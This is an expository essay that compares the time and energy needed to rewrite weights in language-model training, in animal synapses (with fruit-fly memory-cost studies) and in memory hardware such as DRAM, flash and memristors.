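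The model uses a tenth of its weights for each token because it is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network picks six of them for each token. Two more blocks are always active. N is therefore 3.2 billion in the estimate of operations.

Two newer reports, both from October 2026, describe models that started from the weights of earlier models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives roughly 2 million GPU-hours for this continued training, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives about 25,000 GPU-hours for its main stage of 974 billion tokens. These figures exclude the training of the earlier models, so Soofi S is a better guide to how much computing it takes to train a model from scratch.

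The time per update depends on whether it is calculated from GPU-hours or from calendar time. The team had up to 512 GPUs, which would have used up 253,000 GPU-hours in less than 21 days. The run lasted 50 days, so it must have used about 210 GPUs on average. An update took about 1.7 seconds with all 512 running, but averaged 4.1 seconds over the 50 days.

Each update took about 860 GPU-seconds, very little of which was spent writing the new weights. If each update to Soofi S moved the usual 30 bytes per weight, it moved about 950 gigabytes in total. Even the older H100 could move that much in 0.3 seconds, about 1/3,000 of the GPU time for the update. Sending the new weights to every GPU that keeps a copy took additional time, but almost all the GPU time still went to working out how the weights should change.

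*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of smaller models, reports that each update to a model with 3 billion weights used about 2 million tokens and took 0.56 seconds on 160 GPUs. All 3 billion weights could therefore change nearly twice a second.

### Moving the weights to the processor

Arithmetic is fast, but the numbers must first reach the arithmetic circuits. According to Olin-Ammentorp, an H100 has 34 megabytes of registers and 50 megabytes of cache close to those circuits. This fast memory uses six transistors per bit, so it takes a lot of space on the chip. Ten gigabytes of weights would fill it more than a hundred times, so the processor has to bring them in from main memory piece by piece.

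If it did this for one token at a time, each forward pass would need 20 billion operations. The processors used in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which belong to the same family as the H100, sustained about 415 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the arithmetic would take 0.05 milliseconds, but the weights would take 3 milliseconds to arrive, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle about 98% of the time.

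The solution is to process many tokens together, as a batch. Each weight, once loaded, can then serve every token in the batch, and with about 60 tokens the arithmetic takes as long as the loading. Olin-Ammentorp gives a simple formula for the energy that a finished model uses per token. With b inputs in a batch, it is

(ab + k) / b = a + k/b

where k is the fixed cost of loading the weights and a is the extra work for each input. The same reasoning applies to time and to training. As the batch grows, each token's share of the fixed cost shrinks towards zero.

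Training in batches also spreads the work of each update over many tokens. The computer adds up the gradients from all the tokens in a batch and changes the weights once. An average weight in Soofi S takes part in about 15 million operations between changes, while Adam needs only a dozen or so operations to change it.

A brain can't work this way, since it has one stream of experience and has to learn from events as they come. But large batches also have a drawback for the computer. Soofi S had to process 25 million tokens before any of them could change its weights, so text at the start of a batch could help the model with later text only if both were in the same passage.

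### Storing intermediate results

The backward pass needs results from the forward pass, such as the value of h in the small example. In a large model, these results take up much more memory than the weights. Soofi S has 52 layers, and each layer's output for one token is 2,688 numbers. At two bytes per number, one output from every layer for a whole batch would take up 7 terabytes, while the weights, also at two bytes each, take up only 63 gigabytes. The 7 terabytes count only one output per layer, and a real layer produces several intermediate results.

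The team therefore divided each batch into smaller pieces. Each GPU took two passages of 8,192 tokens at a time, ran the forward and backward passes, and kept only the gradients. With 512 GPUs, three of these rounds made up one update.

DeepSeek's engineers also saved memory by discarding many intermediate results and recalculating them in the backward pass. They kept the results that would take the most arithmetic to recreate. Recalculating a result can be better than storing it when memory is scarcer than arithmetic.

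### Combining the gradients

During training, each GPU works on a different part of the batch, so the GPUs have to combine their gradients before the update. They do this over a network that is much slower than a GPU's own memory. In the Soofi S cluster, each GPU had a connection of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second to the other machines. Two-byte gradients for ten billion weights would take 0.4 seconds to cross such a connection, compared with 6 milliseconds to read them from an H100's memory.

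DeepSeek reduced this traffic by rounding the gradients for its experts to two bytes each before sending them, which halved the amount of data. The receiving processors added them up in four-byte precision so that rounding errors wouldn't build up. Good software can also send some data during other calculations, but this rarely removes all the delays. The training in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reached 39 to 42% of the processors' theoretical speed, and the main training stage in *EngGPT2* (2026) reached 21%.

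### Why so many updates?

Training Soofi S took about a million small updates. The learning rate peaked at 0.001 and later fell to 0.00001. With Adam, one update can change a weight by roughly the learning rate, but the change is usually smaller because gradients from different batches partly cancel out.

The number of updates depends heavily on the size of the batch. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights that was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its batches held 101 million tokens at first and 134 million later, so training took only about 140,000 updates. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens usually change the gradient's direction very little.

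Hardware also influences the choice of batch size. Sirovatka and colleagues enlarged the batch during training to process more tokens per second. Making fewer updates doesn't reduce computation proportionally, because every token still needs a forward and backward pass, so the estimate of 6 × N × D doesn't depend on batch size.

### Adding and removing single connections

Changing a weight takes little computation partly because ordinary networks store their weights in tables with an entry for every possible connection. A weight's position in the table shows which two units it connects, so the computer doesn't need a separate record of the wiring. If a network has only a few of the possible connections, the computer can save space by storing only those, but it then has to store an address for each one.

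GPUs are bad at working with such lists. They are fast when they apply the same operation to long runs of neighbouring numbers, but an irregular set of connections makes them access scattered places in memory. Many researchers therefore only simulate missing connections, as *HASTE* (2026) explains. They keep the full table and add a mask, a second table of ones and zeros that switches connections on and off. Removing a connection then takes one quick write to memory, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Without special hardware, the processor multiplies the zeros as well, according to *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026). A layer with 90% of its million possible connections switched off still needs a million multiplications.

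This matters for dynamic sparse training, which changes a network's connections while it learns. In SET, which Mocanu and colleagues introduced in 2018, the network starts with a small random selection of the possible connections. At regular intervals, the program removes some of the connections with weights closest to zero and adds the same number of new ones at random. This resembles Ahmad's account of the cortex, in which weak connections form and disappear while useful ones last.

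RigL, which Evci and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes weak connections in the same way but adds new ones where the gradient is largest, since a new weight there should reduce the error fastest. To find these places, the computer has to calculate gradients for connections that don't yet exist, so it periodically does the work of a full table again. Developers of large language models have made little use of either approach, and *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes the field as underexplored for such models.

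Allowing only regular patterns of connections can make rewiring faster. In *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks*, Tyagi, Iyer and colleagues (2025) restricted connections to diagonal lines across the table of weights. A computer can then store the position of a whole diagonal instead of an address for every weight on it. In image-processing networks with 90% of these connections missing, the method was up to 3.13 times as fast in use and 1.59 times as fast in training as an irregular pattern, with similar accuracy. These figures compare the method with other sparse layers, so they don't show that it is faster than training with full tables.

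This speed requires giving up much of the freedom in the wiring. In a table of 1,000 by 1,000 places with 10% of them filled, a free choice of places can hold up to about 469,000 bits, by the same reasoning that gives the storage capacity of potential synapses. A choice of whole diagonals that wrap round the edges of the table can hold only about 469 bits. Since Tyagi and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, the values of the weights probably carry most of what these networks learn, and the choice of partners matters less than it may in the cortex.

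NVIDIA's chips have built-in support for another regular pattern, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. A mixture of experts is even more regular, because the computer skips whole blocks of weights and can treat each block it uses as an ordinary full table.

Irregular wiring is less of a problem on some other processors. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports that a language model with 7 billion weights ran about four times as fast on ordinary Intel processors with 90% of its connections removed. Avoiding all the work for those connections would have made it ten times as fast. The company Cerebras has also built chips for irregular wiring, so the difficulty comes largely from the design of GPUs, not from storing connections as numbers.

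## How much energy does it take to store a memory?

Changing a connection takes energy as well as time, and an animal gets that energy from food. Most of the direct evidence comes from fruit flies, which are so small that forming a single memory seems to use a noticeable part of their energy reserves. By one estimate, a fly needs about 20 million times as much energy to store a bit as a computer's drive does, though the significance of that ratio depends on what we count as storing a bit.

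### Flies that learned died sooner

A fruit fly can learn that a certain smell comes before a mechanical shock. If the training sessions are spread out, the fly forms a long-term memory, which needs new proteins. If the sessions come in quick succession, it forms anaesthesia-resistant memory, which needs no new proteins and usually fades within four days.

Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies in both ways and then exposed them to extreme stress. Flies that had formed a long-term memory died about 20% sooner than control flies, after allowing for the separate effects of the smell and the shock. Anaesthesia-resistant memory had no clear effect on survival.

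The flies in this experiment may have died of thirst rather than hunger, although later papers usually call it a starvation experiment. According to Alzforum, a news site about Alzheimer's research, the flies had no water either, and Mery and Kawecki give drying out as their example of extreme stress in their summary. A fly that dies of thirst may still have energy left, so the hours of life it lost would be a poor measure of the energy it had used.

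Other experiments are better evidence that energy is involved. Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, found that starved flies stop forming long-term memories that link a smell with a shock. Slow rhythms in two pairs of dopamine-releasing neurons normally allow these memories to form, but the rhythms disappear in starved flies. The researchers gave the neurons a heat-sensitive protein that made them fire above 28°C. Starved flies could then form lasting memories again, but their lives were about a third shorter. According to National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die*, the treatment shortened the lives of flies that had learned to link the smell with the shock, but did not harm flies that had been exposed to only smells or only shocks.

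*Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues, 2017) reports that flies with access to food doubled their sugar intake early in the formation of long-term memory. Energy use rose at the same time in the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre. This rise was both necessary and sufficient for long-term memory to form. The extra energy use therefore helps start the process, and some of it may have little to do with the work of changing synapses.

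The evidence from other insects is mixed. Watrobska (2026) cites evidence that links learning to lower survival in honeybees, but also a study that found no trade-off between learning and reproduction in bumblebees. In mammals, low energy stops late LTP (the phase that needs new proteins) but not early LTP, a pattern similar to the one in flies.

### From lost hours to joules per bit

Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, used the lost hours to estimate how much energy a memory takes. Flies that formed a long-term memory lived about 4.5 hours less. A fly that isn't starving uses energy at a rate of about 7 microwatts, or 7 millionths of a joule per second. If we assume that learning used up the energy that would have kept the fly alive for those hours, the memory took

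4.5 × 3,600 seconds × 0.000007 watts ≈ 0.11 joules

or about 110 millijoules (mJ). The fly uses only about 600 mJ a day, so five or six such memories would take a whole day's energy. The margin of error is plus or minus 100 mJ, nearly as large as the estimate.

A starving fly slows its metabolism, which lowers the estimate. In one experiment, flies on a restricted diet used about 30% less energy. If a fly would have used energy at that lower rate during the hours of life it lost, the memory took about 80 mJ. Flies also don't all die at the moment their reserves reach zero. Girard and colleagues simulated 1,000 flies whose risk of death rose as their reserves fell, and set the energy used for learning at exactly 100 mJ. The average life fell from 32.3 to 27.6 hours, and the method gave an estimate of 95 mJ. The calculation is therefore reasonably accurate if flies die from lack of energy,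 but it can't test that assumption.

The extra sugar provides a second estimate. Flies that had learned took in about 42 mJ more than control flies, equivalent to 2.6 millionths of a gram of sugar, but the amount varied widely, with a standard deviation of 160 mJ. A fly converts less than half of the energy in sugar into ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, which leaves about 20 mJ. Another set of measurements gave an extra intake of 19 mJ. Girard and colleagues consider the two methods roughly consistent at around 100 mJ, but the sugar data would also fit a figure several times smaller.

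The energy per bit also depends on how much the fly stored. It must have stored at least one bit, whether to avoid the smell, and it might also have stored how bad the shock was or where it happened. Girard and colleagues assume 10 bits, which gives 10 mJ per bit. Nobody has measured how many bits the fly stored, and if it stored only one, the result would be 100 mJ per bit.

The paper compares this with a solid-state drive, the usual form of flash storage in a personal computer. The drive can write 3 gigabytes (24 billion bits) per second using 10 watts, or about 0.4 nanojoules per bit. The paper rounds this to 0.5 nanojoules, which is half a billionth of a joule. Even if the fly estimate is ten times too high, the fly still uses about 2 million times as much energy per bit as the drive.

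### What a change costs at the synapse

*Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory* (Karbowski, 2019) estimates the energy used to change a synapse by adding up the chemical steps at a single dendritic spine in a rat's brain. The table shows how many molecules of ATP each of the main steps uses.

| Process at one spine | ATP molecules per minute |
|---|---|
| Passing on signals, at one per second | 8,400,000 |
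| Phosphorylation during LTP | 310,000 to 910,000 |
| Moving receptors around | 8,200 |
| Renewing the spine's internal skeleton | 8,100 |
| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing proteins | 3,700 |

Nearly all the energy that plasticity uses goes to phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group to a protein, which often switches the protein on. All the plasticity processes together use only 4 to 11% as much energy as passing on signals.

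One signal takes about 140,000 ATP molecules. If a synapse stays in this state of heightened chemical activity for an hour, plasticity takes 20 to 56 million, the same energy as 150 to 400 signals. In a brain, then, writing may use only a few hundred times as much energy as reading, although it takes at least 10,000 times as long. This estimate is for changing an existing synapse, and excludes growing a new one.

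The phosphorylation figure is uncertain because good measurements exist for only one of the proteins, an enzyme called CaMKII. Karbowski assumes that about a tenth of the proteins at the synapse become highly active, at a rate similar to CaMKII's. If every protein were that active at every possible site, plasticity would use nearly twice as much energy as signalling.

Even that upper limit can't account for the energy that the flies used. Girard and colleagues quote a rate of 3 million ATP molecules per minute for phosphorylation and calculate that one synapse would use 9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in an hour, so a thousand synapses would use 9 nanojoules. The first version of the paper and its revision both describe this as three orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1,000) below the fly estimate. But the fly estimate of 100 mJ is about 11 million times as much as 9 nanojoules,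 a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Karbowski's main estimates are three to ten times lower than the rate that Girard and colleagues quote, which would make the gap even larger. At 9 picojoules each, 11 billion synapses would have to change to use 100 mJ, far more than a fly's brain contains.

The type of memory doesn't fit either. Only the kind that needs new proteins shortened the flies' lives, yet replacing proteins is one of the smallest energy uses on Karbowski's list. The missing energy may go to replay, in which neurons repeat the activity of an earlier experience, or to some change elsewhere in the body. Girard and colleagues suggest testing this by teaching flies two associations instead of one. If the energy doubled, synaptic changes would probably account for most of it. Until someone does such an experiment, 10 mJ per bit is best understood as the energy the whole animal uses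 to learn.

### Keeping a memory also takes energy

A flash drive can keep its data without power, but a synapse needs energy for as long as it lasts. Half of the proteins on the receiving side of a synapse break down within about four days, according to Karbowski, so a memory that lasts for years has to persist while nearly all its material is replaced. Protein replacement and ordinary phosphorylation in a resting spine together use about 11,000 ATP molecules per minute, roughly 0.1% of what the spine uses for signaling.

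Karbowski also modelled how a synapse's energy use changes with learning. It rose sharply during learning and soon returned almost to its earlier level, while the memory lasted much longer. In most versions of the model, a new memory added only a small fraction to the energy the synapse was already using to maintain older ones. Longer memories usually needed proportionally more energy, but a synapse whose later chemical steps were slow could keep a memory for longer with the same energy.

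Some changes to connections may even save energy later. Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, built a model brain circuit that learned three examples of each of ten kinds of image. Its connections then kept changing during a simulated deep sleep. Afterwards the circuit recognised images more accurately and used less power, because its neurons fired less and its synapses were weaker overall. In a brain that uses most of its synaptic energy for signals, a change that makes signals less frequent could soon save more energy than it used. The simulation doesn't show how large this effect is in a real brain.

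### Learning with fewer lasting changes

If lasting changes are expensive, animals should have evolved ways to learn with fewer of them. Pache and van Rossum (2023), in *Energetically efficient learning in neuronal networks*, review three possible methods. They assume that the energy for a change is proportional to its size, whether the synapse becomes stronger or weaker. The total is then

M = sum of |new weight − old weight| over all synapses and all steps

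By this measure, ordinary training wastes energy. Suppose a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.70 for one example and falls to 0.55 for the next. The changes add up to 0.35, but going directly to 0.55 would have taken a change of only 0.05, a seventh as much. This happens constantly in a network that is learning a lot, because each new example partly undoes the changes made for others. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, calculated the energy used by a single artificial neuron with 1,000 synapses, which can learn to sort at most about 2,000 random patterns into two groups. Learning 1,900 patterns took about 900 times the minimum energy.

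**Skipping correct examples.** The simplest way to save energy is to change nothing when the network already gives the right answer. On its own, this makes the network do badly on new examples, because it learns just enough to get the training examples right. An improved version also keeps training on any example the network has ever got wrong. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the network needed 2.2 times less energy to reach the same accuracy. On a similar set with four times as many images, it needed 8.4 times less, because it could skip more of them. People also seem to learn mainly from mistakes, since feedback improves their performance after an error but has little effect after a correct answer.

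**Changing only a few synapses.** Standard training adjusts almost every weight for every example, so a larger network uses more energy for the same task. van Rossum (2023), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, found that learning MNIST to 95% accuracy takes at least 100 million synaptic updates. A network with ten times as many units in its middle layer needs five to six times as many updates. Calculating all the changes but making only the largest saves energy. Different examples then change different synapses, so the whole network can still learn. The saving would reach about 1,000-fold in a network the size of a macaque monkey's primary visual cortex, which has some 300 billion synapses.

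Choosing at random which synapses can change can also save energy, but only if the choice stays the same throughout training. When van Rossum picked a new random set each time, the network learned more slowly and saved no energy.

**Storing changes in a temporary form first.** In the third method, called synaptic caching, each synapse has a temporary part and a lasting part, and its strength is the sum of the two. New changes go into the temporary part, where opposite changes cancel out without using much energy. Once the temporary part of any synapse passes a threshold, the neuron makes the changes at all its synapses permanent and starts again. A low threshold wastes energy on permanent changes that later examples will reverse. With a high threshold, the temporary changes may fade before they are made permanent. If temporary changes didn't fade and took no energy to maintain, caching would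 reduce the energy for learning MNIST by a factor of 10 to 100.

Caching fits what experiments show about real synapses. When energy is low, early LTP, which fades, still occurs, but late LTP, which lasts, stops. One strongly active synapse can also help others on the same neuron keep their changes, much as in the model. But Pache and van Rossum acknowledge that they are guessing when they assume that energy depends on the size of each change. A brain might also change few synapses for other reasons, such as to avoid overwriting older memories.

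Computers already use something like caching when they train in batches, but they would gain much less than a brain from making fewer lasting changes. Writing the weights took only about 1/3,000 of the GPU time in the training of Soofi S, so eliminating that step would hardly have reduced the training time. Skipping examples the network already gets right is more useful, because the computer also avoids the backward pass for them. This made training 1.2 times as fast on MNIST and 7.6 times as fast on the larger set. But the networks in these tests were trained on one example at a time, and the gain could be smaller with large batches.

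### Copying a bit and finding one

The comparison between a fly and a drive has a serious flaw, because the drive only copies bits it is given, while the fly has to work out from experience which smell matters and then change the synapses that will make it avoid that smell. Training a model is a closer match, because the right weights are also unknown at the start.

The Soofi S model has 31.6 billion weights, which fill 63 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving them to a solid-state drive at 0.5 nanojoules per bit takes about 250 joules, the energy a 10-watt drive uses in 25 seconds.

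The training run took about 253,000 GPU-hours. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 1 kilowatt, and the rest of the computer and the cooling add to that. If we allow 1.5 kilowatts for each GPU, training took 380 megawatt-hours, or about 1.4 trillion joules. Training therefore took more than five billion times as much energy as saving one copy of the weights.

To calculate the energy per bit, we need to know how much the weights retain from the training text. A two-byte weight can hold 16 bits, but experiments suggest that a model uses only part of this. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on made-up facts and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. At these rates, Soofi S could retain 63 to 114 billion bits,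 which would mean 12 to 22 joules per bit.

That is more than a thousand times the estimate for the fly. But only a tiny share of that energy went to writing. If writing also took about 1/3,000 of the total, it came to 4 to 7 mJ per retained bit, which happens to be close to the fly's 10 mJ. The computer's figure is this high because the computer rewrote every weight about a million times.

### A person's memory in bits

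In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much an adult remembers. He used measurements of how quickly people take in and forget information, and estimates of how much they need to know for everyday tasks. His results were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to 16 billion joules over 25 years. Dividing that energy by a billion bits gives 16 joules per bit, which is within the range for Soofi S.

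The answer is very different if we count what synapses could hold. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 distinguishable sizes, based on how much dendritic spines vary in size. At that rate, 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses could hold 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest memory in Olin-Ammentorp's survey of 170 AI processors is 288 gigabytes, so the brain could hold at least 200 times as much.

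| What we count | Energy | Bits | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to a solid-state drive | 10 joules per second | 24 billion per second | about 0.5 nanojoules |
| One long-term memory in a fly | about 100 mJ | 10 (assumed) | about 10 mJ |
| Training Soofi S | 1.4 trillion joules | 63 to 114 billion | 12 to 22 joules |
| 25 years of a human brain, by what people remember | 16 billion joules | 1 billion | 16 joules |
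| 25 years of a human brain, by the sizes of its spines | 16 billion joules | 470 trillion to 4.7 quadrillion | 3 to 34 microjoules |

The two human figures assume the same energy use but differ by a factor of 470,000 to 4.7 million because they use different estimates of how much the brain stores. Landauer's estimate is too low for everything the brain stores, since it covers what people can show they remember and leaves out much of what they need to see, walk or speak. The estimate from spines leaves out the information in the choice of which neurons to connect. It also measures capacity, much of which may hold nothing useful or store the same thing many times.

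If mammals needed the 10 mJ per bit estimated for flies, storing Landauer's billion bits would take roughly 10 million joules, as much as the brain uses in six days. Filling even the lower estimate of synaptic capacity would take about 300 times as much energy as the brain uses in 25 years. So either a mammal uses far less energy per bit than a fly does, or most of the capacity in its synapses never holds separately learned information.

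The match between a person and Soofi S is mostly a coincidence. A brain uses its 20 watts to see, move and think, and it would use most of that energy even if it learned nothing. In imaging experiments, stimulation raises the brain's energy use by only about 10%. If plasticity takes 4 to 11% of the total, each of Landauer's bits would take 0.6 to 1.8 joules. This estimate applies Karbowski's figures beyond what they measured, since they come from rats and compare plasticity with signalling alone. The comparison would also be unfair if we counted only the energy of writing for the computer but all the energy the brain uses.

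We could also count more energy on either side. A whole human body uses about 100 watts, and a learner needs a body to move around and gather information. Over 25 years this comes to 79 billion joules, a figure Olin-Ammentorp uses to compare a generation of human life with training a model of 10 billion weights. Training Soofi S took about 17 times as much energy as the human figure, and it has just over three times as many weights as that model. The human figure leaves out the energy used by evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before birth, and by parents and teachers. The figure for Soofi S leaves out failed experiments, preparing the training text and manufacturing the chips.

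Energy per bit also leaves out the advantage of being able to copy a trained model, whereas each person has to learn the same thing separately. Copying the model to a million drives takes about 250 joules per drive. The training energy then comes to about 1.4 million joules per copy, less than a human brain uses in a day.

Using the stored information also takes energy. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models on current GPUs use less energy per word if they answer many people at once. Much of that advantage disappears when a model serves only one person, because it can't process requests in batches.

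## Would chips built more like brains still be cheap to rewrite?

Computers can rewrite weights quickly and with little energy because they keep them in memory that loses its contents within a fraction of a second unless its circuits keep renewing them. Memory that lasts for years without power usually takes more time or energy to write, and often wears out. Engineers are building chips that, like brains, store weights permanently where they are used, and changing the weights in these chips involves some of the same difficulties as changing connections in a brain.

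### Why a lasting change takes effort

A memory cell needs two distinct states with an energy barrier between them. Heat constantly jostles the cell, and now and then a random push carries it over the barrier and flips the bit. The average time before this happens is roughly

retention time ≈ t₀ × e^(E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier, kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, and t₀ is the time between pushes, about a nanosecond for a magnetic bit. A barrier of 40 kT gives about 7.5 years and one of 60 kT gives 3.6 billion years. *Energy-efficient switching of nanomagnets for computing* (2018) therefore describes a bit with a 60 kT barrier as extremely stable. A large memory still needs a barrier at least that high, because any of its bits can fail. The weights of Soofi S fill about 500 billion bits, so even at 60 kT one of them would flip every two or three days.

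Writing means crossing the same barrier on purpose. In magnetic memory, an electric current switches the bit, and *A Perspective on Electrical Generation of Spin Current* (2022) explains that the height of the barrier sets the minimum current. *A quasi-analytical model for energy-delay-reliability tradeoff studies during write operations* (2012) reports that the current and the time needed to switch the bit both rise in proportion to the barrier.

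Retention time rises much faster, because it depends exponentially on the barrier. *A Cache Energy Optimization Technique for STT-RAM Last Level Cache* (2013) cites write times for three versions of a 4-megabyte magnetic memory. A write takes 3 nanoseconds if the data must last 10 milliseconds, 6 nanoseconds for one second, and 11 nanoseconds for ten years. The ten-year version keeps data about 30 billion times as long as the 10-millisecond version, but takes less than four times as long to write.

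Stability makes any memory harder to write, but physics doesn't require writing to take hours. We can compare memories by dividing how long they last by how long they take to write. Strukov (2015), in *Endurance*, puts this ratio at more than 10 billion for flash. A synapse that took an hour to form and lasted ten years would have a ratio of only about 88,000. The brain must be slow mostly because it needs to make and deliver new proteins.

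It is hard, though, to make a barrier that is high while the cell stores its bit but easy to cross during a write, preferably at a low voltage. Engineers call this the voltage-time dilemma. *Resistance switching devices based on amorphous insulator-metal thin films* (2014) cites a calculation that one simple type of cell can't combine ten-year retention with write pulses of 100 nanoseconds or less at 1 volt or less. To get around this, the paper proposes a material whose barrier changes between programming and storage.

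A more recent laboratory device also seems to avoid the dilemma. *Nonvolatile single-ion memory with picosecond switching* (2026) describes a memory made from a single layer of boron nitride. Pulses of around 100 picoseconds switch it, using about 310 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit. That is over a thousand times the energy of a 60 kT barrier, so the device is still far from the physical minimum. A usable memory would need billions of these cells that behave alike and survive repeated writing.

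### DRAM and flash

The main memory of an H100 is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each cell stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The charge leaks away, so the memory must regularly read every cell and write it back. Modern DDR5 memory does this every 32 milliseconds (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Memory Specialization*). Reading a cell also disturbs its charge, so each read has to end with a write. This is one reason reading and writing take about the same time in a computer.

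Flash stores a bit as electrons trapped inside an insulator. To write, the chip applies more than 10 volts to force electrons through the insulating layer. It has to erase a whole block of cells before it can overwrite one. The table compares the two with magnetic memory, using rounded textbook values.

| | DRAM | NAND flash | Magnetic memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read | about 10 nanoseconds | about 10 microseconds | about 10 nanoseconds |
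| Time to write | about 10 nanoseconds | 100 microseconds to 1 millisecond | about 10 nanoseconds |
| How long a bit lasts | 32 to 64 milliseconds without a refresh | over 10 years | over 10 years |
| Rewrites before it wears out | over 10 million billion | about 10,000 or more | up to a million billion |

Flash wears out because writing pushes the insulator close to its limits. Strukov notes that the electric field is already near the strength at which the material breaks down. In his model, damage is another barrier, higher than the one for switching, and a stronger push makes it easier to cross both. The number of rewrites a cell survives is then about

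(write time / t₀)^(damage barrier / switching barrier − 1)

With a t₀ of 10 picoseconds, a write time of 100 nanoseconds and a damage barrier twice the switching barrier, the cell survives about 10,000 rewrites. If a higher voltage makes writing 100 times as fast, it survives only about 100. If the damage barrier is three times the switching barrier, the cell survives about 100 million rewrites at the slower speed and 10,000 at the faster one. Strukov has only partial experimental support for the formula, from measurements of thin insulating films.

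Training would quickly wear out flash. Training Soofi S took about a million updates over 50 days, so flash cells that last 10,000 rewrites would have worn out in about half a day. DRAM doesn't wear out this way, but it has to keep rewriting weights that haven't changed. If the memory used for Soofi S was refreshed at the DDR5 rate, each weight was rewritten about 130 times between training updates.

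Magnetic memory looks better than both in the table, but neither it nor any other memory that keeps data without power has replaced DRAM in servers. In *Managed-Retention Memory*, Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues (2025) blame low density, complex manufacturing and the decision to design such memories to hold data for ten years, which makes them slower, less efficient and quicker to wear out. The weights of a model in use don't need to last that long, because a drive holds another copy. Replacing them every hour for five years would take only 44,000 writes per cell, while the processor reads all the weights for every token it generates. Legtchenko and colleagues therefore propose memory that holds data for only hours or days, so that reads can be faster and use less energy.

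In *Memory as a Temporal Resource*, Jackson (2026) suggests that software should specify how long the memory must keep each piece of data. In his simulation, a permanent write takes six times as much energy as one that lasts 128 nanoseconds, though he chose these figures for illustration and didn't measure them. The brain has something similar in early and late LTP.

### Calculating inside the memory

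Some chips do calculations in the same place they store weights, so they don't have to move the weights. Many of these chips use memristors, components whose resistance changes in response to an electrical pulse and stays changed after the pulse ends. The chips store weights as the memristors' conductance, or how easily current flows through them.

By Ohm's law, the current through a memristor is its conductance G multiplied by the voltage V. If several memristors feed the same wire, their currents add up:

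I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

This is the weighted sum that an artificial unit calculates, with voltages as the inputs. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often use two memristors for each weight and subtract one current from the other. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 memristors can do a million multiplications at once without fetching any weights.

A stronger or longer pulse can change the conductance. In some memristors, the pulse moves charged atoms to build or break a conducting thread through an insulator. Others use a ferroelectric material, which contains small regions with a built-in electric direction, and the pulse reverses some of them. The direction of the pulse determines whether the conductance rises or falls. Engineers call these changes long-term potentiation and depression, after the corresponding changes in synapses.

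Using a trained network on such a chip is fairly easy. The chip can write each weight once, check the result and correct it with more pulses. After that, it only has to read the weights at a low voltage. Training is harder because it needs a huge number of small and accurate changes, and memristors have trouble with this in several ways:

- **Imprecise steps.** The same pulse can change two memristors by different amounts, and the value may drift afterwards. More careful writing helps. In phase-change memory, which stores data in the structure of a glassy material, a value written in three steps holds for 2 seconds and one written in seven steps holds for 51 minutes, according to *Retention-Aware RISC-V ISA Extension and Memory Controller on FPGA for MLC NVM* (2026).
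- **Uneven steps.** Suppose a memristor is at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a pulse up adds 0.01 and a pulse down removes 0.03. One of each should cancel out, but the weight falls by 0.02. Repeated pairs push it towards its symmetry point, the value at which both steps are the same size. Gradients from different examples often cancel out during training, so this drift can overwrite what the network has learned.
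- **Wear.** Resistive memories of this kind survive somewhere between a million and a trillion rewrites.

Writing also takes far more energy than reading. *Energy-convergence trade off for the training of neural networks on bio-inspired hardware* (Garg, Uriarte Vicandi and colleagues, 2025) gives less than a femtojoule (a thousandth of a picojoule) for a read and between a picojoule and a nanojoule for a write. A write therefore takes at least 1,000 times as much energy as a read, and possibly more than a million times. Karbowski estimates a gap of only a few hundredfold for a synapse.

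Whether this matters depends on how often the weights change. If memristors had stored the weights of Soofi S, writing every weight a million times would have taken at most about 34 million joules, or 1/40,000 of the energy the real training run used. But if the chip had updated the active weights after every token, as a brain-like learner might, writing would have taken between 85 billion and 85 trillion joules. The upper figure is 60 times the energy of the real run. Each weight would also have changed 2.7 trillion times on average, more than any of these memristors can withstand.

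### Shorter pulses or fewer updates?

Garg and colleagues looked for the pulse length that uses the least energy over a whole training run. They measured how the conductance of ferroelectric devices changed with pulses from 20 nanoseconds to 0.2 milliseconds long (the paper's main text gives 2 milliseconds). They then used the measurements to simulate training a network with about 208,000 weights on MNIST.

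The best results came from a method, much like synaptic caching, that adds up the requested changes in ordinary digital memory and sends a pulse only when the total passes a threshold. With it, the network reached 95% accuracy at every pulse length.

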